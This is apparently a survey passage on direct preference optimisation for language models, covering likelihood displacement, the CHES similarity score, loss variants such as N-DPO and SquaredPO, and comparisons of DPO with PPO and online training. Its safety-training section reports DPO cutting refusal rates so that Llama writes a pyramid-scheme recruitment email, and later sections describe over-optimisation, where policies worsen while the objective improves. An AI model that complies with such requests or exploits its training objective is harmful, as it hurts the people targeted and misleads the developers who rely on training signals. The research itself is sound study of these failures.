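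The score also depends on the lengths of the two responses. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the example pair would score 6 × 3 − 36 = −18. With the lengths swapped, it would score 3 × 6 − 9 = +9. Length also matters for real embeddings, because over 99% of the inner products for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback are positive. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a longer dispreferred response. Summed losses collapsed on this kind of pair in earlier experiments. A length-normalised version of the score divides each sum by its number of tokens.

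To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it and trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the log-likelihood of the preferred responses more, and training on the lowest-scoring subset raised it. Two other similarity measures, edit distance and the inner product of the final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

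### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement had its most serious consequence when Razin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, sampled two responses to each from the model being trained, and preferred refusals to compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts. In those cases, a separate reward model chose the preferred one.

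After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. When asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, Llama produced two nearly identical refusals before training but wrote the email afterwards.

A pair of two refusals resembles a pair that prefers "No" to "Never", because lowering the likelihood of one response also lowers the likelihood of the other. Training on only refusal pairs made the model refuse less often, and so did training on only pairs in which both responses complied.

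Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: adding a supervised term, using human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant response, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-likelihood.

| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
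| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering increased refusals more, even though the preferred responses still lost much of their likelihood. This result counts against using that likelihood as a measure of safety, because the model can refuse more often while giving less probability to the particular refusals in its training data.

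Some of filtering's benefit may come from training less. There were about 370 training prompts, so keeping 5% leaves about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more pairs were kept. Razin and colleagues also used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times DPO's usual default and probably made the damage worse. The human-labelled runs used 10⁻⁶, so their better results don't come from the data alone.

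Filtering also discards any useful information in the similar pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, propose using those pairs without a gradient. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each one raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the dispreferred one's. It then combines the yes-or-no results into an update. A change that lowers both likelihoods fails the check, however much it widens the margin. They report improvements over existing direct methods on five model families. But ComPO selects pairs whose responses are about equally likely, and such responses can differ in content. It therefore does not necessarily select the same pairs as CHES.

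### Adding a supervised term

SLiC-HF and CPO use a supervised term, −λ log π(τ⁺), which contributes λ‖g⁺‖² to the change in log π(τ⁺) and so always pushes it up. If g⁺ · g⁻ is 1.5 times ‖g⁺‖², as for "No" and "Never" in the one-dimensional illustration, DPO with β = 0.1 initially contributes −0.025‖g⁺‖². Any λ above 0.025 would then stop log π(τ⁺) from falling on that pair.

A related method, DPOP, gives the preferred response's log-ratio a larger coefficient, but only while that response is less likely than under the reference policy. In the three-response example, a coefficient of 6 would cut the margin from 3.9 to 0.4, so the policy could no longer reduce the loss much by making both responses less likely.

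Im and colleagues tested both methods on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates, together with N-DPO, their own method.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with supervised term | DPOP | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

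The supervised term lowered chat quality on all three models relative to plain DPO, and badly on Llama. But on Mistral it raised the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.9 points, while plain DPO lowered it by 2.8. The term may have worked better for Razin and colleagues because their preferred responses came from the model itself. Other models wrote the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, and training a model to imitate those can make its own responses worse.

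### Limiting the dispreferred gradient

A decomposed loss separates the upward and downward parts of DPO's gradient so that each can have its own coefficient. In the softmax example, halving the downward part changes the log-probabilities of the preferred, dispreferred and third responses by +1.23, −0.27 and −0.12 per unit of step size, instead of +1, −1 and 0. The preferred response gains more, with some of the added probability coming from the third response, but the margin grows by 1.5 instead of 2. CPL's λ, which multiplies the dispreferred log-likelihood, has a similar effect.

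*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's weight should shrink for such pairs, but it often shrinks too little. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.40 by the time the dispreferred response has become a hundred times less likely.

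*ACPO* (2026) constrains the preferred and dispreferred sides of the loss differently, again for models that handle images. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then declined, markedly after step 1,000. Under ACPO it stayed fairly steady, and most of the change was in the reward of dispreferred responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to push down dispreferred responses less strongly and also reports much less squeezing.

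The downward push may still be worth keeping. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's gradient into the same two parts and measures whether each moves the model towards the state it eventually reaches. Early in training, the upward part moves the model towards that state and the downward part pushes against this movement. Even so, the study suggests that the downward part may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, so a loss that damps it heavily could lose that advantage.

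### Normalising the implicit reward

N-DPO, the method of Im and colleagues, is length-normalised DPO with a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability:

λ · ( log [ (p⁺ + p⁻) / (p⁺_ref + p⁻_ref) ] )²

Here p is a response's probability per token, exp(log π(τ)/T), and p_ref is the same quantity under the reference policy. For one-token responses, if the preferred and dispreferred probabilities fall from 0.1 each to 0.05 and 0.001, the penalty is 1.87λ. If they instead move to 0.196 and 0.004, the margin is the same but there is no penalty, and the third response stays at 0.8. The example pair's penalty is almost zero because its two per-token probabilities moved in opposite directions by similar amounts.

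On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell less with N-DPO than with DPO. The length-corrected win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, a relative gain of 15%, although the abstract reports more than 20%. N-DPO raised the benchmark average by 3.0 points over the starting model, while DPO lowered it by 3.3. Setting λ to zero gave lower AlpacaEval scores, so averaging alone does not explain the gains.

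The same penalty helped SimPO less. It slightly lowered the length-corrected win rate on Mistral and Llama. On OLMo, it raised the win rate from 5.2% to 8.7%, but scores on the benchmarks fell by 4.8 points, compared with 0.7 for plain SimPO.

### Other divergences

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in the RLHF objective. They replace the KL divergence with a more general measure,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(τ) · f( π(τ)/π_ref(τ) )

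which equals the KL divergence when f(t) = t log t. The DPO derivation still works for many choices of f, and the score of a response becomes β · f′(π/π_ref).

Pipano and colleagues notice that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises only responses in the dataset. At the optimum of that objective, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, every response in the data has at most c times its reference probability, where c is the ratio at which f is smallest. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so even the preferred response loses at least 63% of its reference probability. Avoiding this requires c to be at least 1, but they have not proved that this condition is sufficient.

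Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which is smallest at t = 1 and gives a score of β · log(t)/t. Preferred responses still lost probability, but much less than under DPO, and only 4.2% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling throughout. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
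| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevents the decline but never gets much above 50%, and its formula suggests two reasons. The score peaks when a response is e times as likely as under the reference policy, so the loss lowers a preferred response's likelihood beyond that point. The loss also flattens early. At β = 0.01, the value in these runs, a dispreferred response that has become 200 times less likely gives a scaled margin of about 11, compared with 0.05 under DPO. SquaredPO may therefore avoid the decline largely by changing the policy less. Running DPO with a larger β would help test this.

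### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts from 2026 give different causes for the drop in the preferred trajectory's likelihood. Im and colleagues attribute it to an unnormalised implicit reward, and Pipano and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the KL penalty. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes it to the downward gradient, which it finds grows rapidly along directions in which the loss curves sharply.

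The first two explanations address why the loss permits displacement, and the third addresses how training produces it, so they are partly compatible. But the KL penalty can't be the general cause, because SimPO has no such penalty and its preferred responses can also become less likely. Pipano and colleagues' result also concerns just one of several objectives that lead to the same loss. Another is the ordinary RLHF objective, whose optimum can make the preferred response more likely.

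The sharpness paper treats squeezing and displacement as the same thing, but Razin and colleagues prove that squeezing can occur without displacement. An explanation based on the downward gradient must therefore also account for why the upward gradient fails to compensate. Overlapping gradients explain this failure, and the CHES experiments support that explanation with a prediction made before training. Similarity is therefore the best-supported explanation of which pairs make the preferred trajectory less likely, though no one has yet tested it against the newer accounts on the same data.

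The likelihood of preferred responses can rise during training, as it did for Razin and colleagues' human-labelled pairs, even if supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference policy to imitate those responses. For responses sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so preferred responses that resemble those samples should also lose likelihood on average. But preferred responses are selected through comparisons rather than sampled at random, so this average need not apply to them.

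### When displacement is harmless

Sometimes the preferred response ought to become less likely. Suppose the three responses have true rewards of 3.9, 0 and 4.8, and β is 1. The optimal RLHF policy then gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.001 and 0.949, because the first response is better than the second but the third is better still. If the third response's reward were 0, the optimal probabilities would be 0.85, 0.02 and 0.14. Both policies have a raw margin of 3.9 between the first two responses, so comparisons of those two cannot show which policy is right.

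The likelihood of any particular long response matters little in itself. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 300-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, so no one would see that exact answer before or after training. Much of the fall in likelihood also comes from the large single-token drops that Im and colleagues found, which helps explain how a model can write better while its preferred responses become less likely. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, the preferred summaries had already lost likelihood after one epoch, when the model was still doing about as well as at the start, and quality declined only later.

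Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Displacement is less risky for open-ended questions, because many have plenty of good answers and a capable starting model already gives most of its probability to reasonable ones. It is riskier for refusals, because the most likely alternative may be compliance. It is riskier still for mathematics, where only a few responses are correct and almost any shift away from them is harmful.

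## How these objectives compare with RLHF in practice

Comparing a model trained with a direct loss to one trained with RLHF on the same preferences is a more useful test than checking likelihoods, which alone cannot show whether the model is good. DPO did better in the first such comparisons, but RLHF did better in most of those from 2024. Researchers have since focused less on the loss and more on where the training responses come from.

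### What each method trains, stores and samples

The methods differ in the networks they need and in whether the policy generates text during training. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy has just generated and a reward model has labelled.

| Method | Trains | Also keeps available | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | None |
| Online DPO | Reward model, then policy | Reference policy, reward model | Two or more per prompt |
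| PPO | Reward model, then policy and value function | Reference policy, reward model | Throughout training |
| GRPO | Policy, after a reward model if no program can check answers | Reference policy, reward model or checker | A group per prompt |

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that generating responses is usually slow, so DPO, which doesn't generate any during training, saves time as well as memory. A DPO run can also compute the reference policy's log-likelihoods once, before training, because neither that policy nor the dataset changes. GRPO uses fewer resources than PPO because it drops the value function, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as GRPO's main innovation.

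A method that samples its own responses can also learn from prompts that nobody has labelled. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on grade-school maths problems with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to 62%.

### The original tests of DPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also supplied the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. Because that version of PPO used the true reward, errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap, and PPO must have optimised the objective less well.

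The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, and both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries became as bad as the original GPT-J's. Human raters preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. On news articles, which neither method used for training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

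The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia 2.8B. Their stand-in for PPO was to generate 128 responses per prompt and use a reward model to select the best. DPO did as well as this stand-in or better, but that is only weak evidence of how DPO compares with PPO.

### The 2024 comparisons with PPO

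In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) improved the implementation of PPO and found that it outperformed DPO. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates responses, labels them and trains on the new pairs. The first three rows of the table are for Llama 2 7B and the last two are for Code Llama 34B.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
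|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

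On the dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. The October 2026 tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still gives these win rates when it discusses DPO's weaknesses.

The largest gaps are on code, where the model trained with DPO ended up writing meaningless fragments. But PPO's reward there came from running the programs on test cases, so the last two rows compare DPO with reinforcement learning from test results rather than with RLHF. PPO's success on code also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of introductory problems with PPO and 30.0% with plain imitation.

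Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they trained Tulu 2 13B with both methods on the same preference data and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

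PPO is ahead on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5). Its models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain part of the gain. With Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead here, but the table shows the reverse.)

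A direct loss can still perform as well as newer reinforcement learning algorithms. In Chen and Yuille's tests on customer-service agents, for example, single-step DPO slightly outperformed GRPO.

### Online and offline training with one loss

PPO and DPO differ in their data and loss, among other things, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss for both online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The offline runs trained on a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy generated the pairs, and a preference model fitted to the same dataset labelled them. The policies had 770 million parameters. A second preference model, with 11 billion parameters, was used in place of human raters to label the original data and judge the final policies.

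The best online policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), by a larger margin on summarisation and helpfulness. Online training also generally did better at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO's loss in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the new preference pair. Online and offline DPO used the same settings and number of updates, and GPT-4o judged the results. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed.

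Offline DPO trains on both trajectories in the example pair, however rarely the policy produces them. If the example policy generated 25 responses, there would be about an 11% chance that they included the preferred trajectory and a 61% chance that they included the dispreferred one. So online training would mostly compare other responses.

The online advantage is odd because the reward model came from the same human comparisons, and generating more text cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove a version of the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, so something in practice must break it.

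### Fresh samples from the current policy

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better only because its data covers more kinds of response. They recorded every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on general chat, though slight shuffling did no harm. A pair is therefore most useful while the policy is still likely to produce similar responses.

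Offline training on pairs of responses from a finished online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though those responses were much better than the original ones. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

One of Swamy and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation, although they argue for a different one. They built an offline dataset entirely from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. The first round of online DPO did only about as well as offline DPO, so most of the online advantage disappeared when the fixed pairs came from the policy itself. A further online round still improved the offline DPO model. By then the policy had moved away from the model that wrote the original pairs, so fresh samples could help again.

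The lack of a KL penalty explains at most part of the gap between DPO and online methods. Swamy and colleagues note that adding one to DPO, as Song and colleagues did, does not fully close the gap. Larger models do not remove it either. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the gap narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

### Separate reward models and implicit rewards

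A separate reward model may also judge new responses better than DPO's implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward of the same size, fitted to the same data:

- a network that outputs one score for the whole response;
- the summed log-likelihood, without a reference policy;
- DPO's implicit reward.

On held-out comparisons, the network that outputs a single score did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many generated summaries. The held-out comparisons resembled the training data, so the implicit reward was weaker even on familiar kinds of response.

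Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rules. DPO has to learn the policy directly, and with it the value of each possible next token. Shi and colleagues concluded something similar from their analysis of sparse rewards. The explanation is supported by the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones.

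Swamy and colleagues then tried two tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. Online training added about one point at most with two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Both results fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries, so the data has fewer to miss. A reward model can hardly learn to predict ROUGE-L for a new post without seeing the human summary, so online training would have had poor labels.

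A more accurate reward model does not always improve the policy much. When Ivison and colleagues increased their reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the gain from using it to pick the best of 16 responses rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. For policies trained offline, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between how accurately a policy classifies preference pairs and the quality of the text it generates.

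### Tuning

The results of some published comparisons depend more on how PPO was implemented than on the method itself. Xu and colleagues showed this by adding three improvements to PPO one after another. The table gives the share of introductory APPS problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
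| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference policy as well | 44.4% |

Someone who tested only basic PPO would have concluded that iterative DPO, at 34.2%, was much better than PPO. The improvements to PPO mattered little on dialogue, where the basic version already scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611.

Tuning does not explain the gap between online and offline training well. Tang and colleagues tried many settings offline but used one fixed configuration online, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively, then reused its settings online. If anything, these choices favoured offline training. Poor tuning better explains the conflicts between studies, such as DPO's easy win over PPO on movie reviews.

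### How much of the gap online DPO closes

On dialogue, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. PPO still won 36% to 28% in comparisons judged by GPT-4. On SafeRLHF, the share of safe responses rose from 86.7% after the first round of iterative DPO to 99.9% after the fourth, level with PPO, but the responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

Iterative DPO made the model worse at writing code. Bad rewards were not the cause, because the labels came from running the programs and were nearly perfect. The problem may have been how the pairs were built. The model wrote five programs per problem, and often none of them worked. Xu and colleagues then used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so many pairs again contained text that the policy would rarely produce. PPO can also learn from a problem where all five programs fail, by lowering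 the probability of each one, whereas DPO needs a preferred response to learn from them.

Online DPO closes much of the gap between DPO and RLHF on conversational tasks, though the evidence on code is discouraging. It also loses most of DPO's simplicity, because it needs every network PPO uses except the value function.

### Over-optimisation

Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but the policies they train can still get worse while the training objective keeps improving. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, both online and offline. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had wondered whether a slight late decline in DPO's dialogue results was a sign of this. Later studies found much larger declines, including in Pipano and colleagues' four-epoch DPO runs and in Çağatan and Akgün's SimPO runs at a high learning rate.

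Xu and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered, wrong response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

A loss that keeps strongly updating the policy on a preference it has already learned may make the policy worse. Alfano and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find new losses for a simulated robot. The best ones updated the policy more strongly as the preferred trajectory became more likely relative to the dispreferred one. They beat every standard loss on that robot but did badly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, because text datasets cover a far smaller share of possible behaviour than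 their robot data did.

How long a model can train before it gets worse also depends on the test. When Ivison and colleagues trained longer with PPO, scores on AlpacaEval kept rising while accuracy on maths and on following precise instructions fell. Anyone who tunes a method only on a chat benchmark could miss these declines.

### Direct losses under equal tuning

Poor tuning can make a direct loss look bad, just as it can with PPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight direct losses after the same supervised fine-tuning. Its main comparison tests at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss.

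Four of the losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, are pairwise, meaning that they depend on the difference between the two scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are what Gorbatovski and colleagues call pointwise. These raise the preferred score and lower the dispreferred one separately. With s for a response's score, the simplest example of each kind is

L_pairwise = −log σ( βs⁺ − βs⁻ )

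L_pointwise = −log σ( βs⁺ ) − log σ( −βs⁻ )

The ranges below run from the worst to the best loss of each kind.

| Test | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0–21.5% | 13.5–17.3% |

The choice of loss hardly mattered for summarization. Every pairwise loss scored higher than every pointwise one with both the 8B model and Mistral 7B. The differences among the pairwise losses were about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, and no pairwise loss was consistently best. With Mistral, SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard and IPO scored highest on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

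This result is a little surprising given likelihood displacement. A pointwise loss can change when both scores fall together, but a pairwise loss doesn't, so one might expect the pointwise loss to produce better models. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down. They expect this to matter only on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model has enough capacity for those shifts but not for the harder pairs as well.

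The training recipe mattered more than the choice among pairwise losses. ORPO normally combines imitation and preference training in one stage, and scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval that way. With imitation as a separate first stage, it scored 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. ORPO's poor results elsewhere may come from its one-stage recipe.

Alfano and colleagues also tuned each loss separately, this time for a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk without using one leg. The data were 1,280 pairs of trajectories with 1,000 steps each. Some trajectories came from a robot that used all its legs, and others came from one trained for the new task. The first robot earned a reward of 1,700 on the task, and the second earned 3,900. The table gives the average reward after training.

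| Loss | Clean pairs | Mixed quality | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Imitation only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |

In the mixed-quality data, about half the pairs compare two trajectories from the same robot. SimPO performs best on clean and mixed data but collapses when 30% of the labels are wrong. CPO, which includes an imitation term, performs much better with those wrong labels, as does imitation alone. IPO's steep fall is consistent with its squared loss, which produces large updates towards a wrong label when the policy assigns higher likelihood to the other trajectory. SimPO's averaging over trajectory length can't explain its results here, because every trajectory had the same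 length.

### The effect of the data

In the same experiments, the preference data had a large effect on reward. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's reward by about 2,000 points, whereas the four preference losses in the table differ by at most 233 points on clean pairs.

Ivison and colleagues trained the same language model with DPO on 14 datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data never raised the average by more than 1.2 points. The two lowest scores came from Chatbot Arena data, which sharply reduced safety. Without them, the scores ranged from 56.2 to 61.0, a spread still about four times the largest gain from PPO.

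More data did not reliably help. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave almost the same score as Anthropic's 158,530 dialogue pairs and a higher score than 500,000 pairs from Reddit. The labels also mattered. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and choosing the preferred response by their average gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall rating.

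### Direct losses in current training pipelines

Developers can now combine direct losses with reinforcement learning. The open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 were trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then with length-normalised DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference pairs can teach qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check. For maths and code, a program can score any number of new attempts without a reward model, and DPO's failure on CodeContests suggests that fixed pairs are a poor substitute.

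Reinforcement learning has since received more of the attention. Swamy and colleagues note that the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned from their own samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) calls GRPO the new mainstream paradigm, although this is a remark in a literature review, not a survey of developers. GRPO has also weakened one of the original arguments for DPO, because GRPO needs no value function and, on checkable tasks, no reward model either, so the main extra computation is generating the responses.
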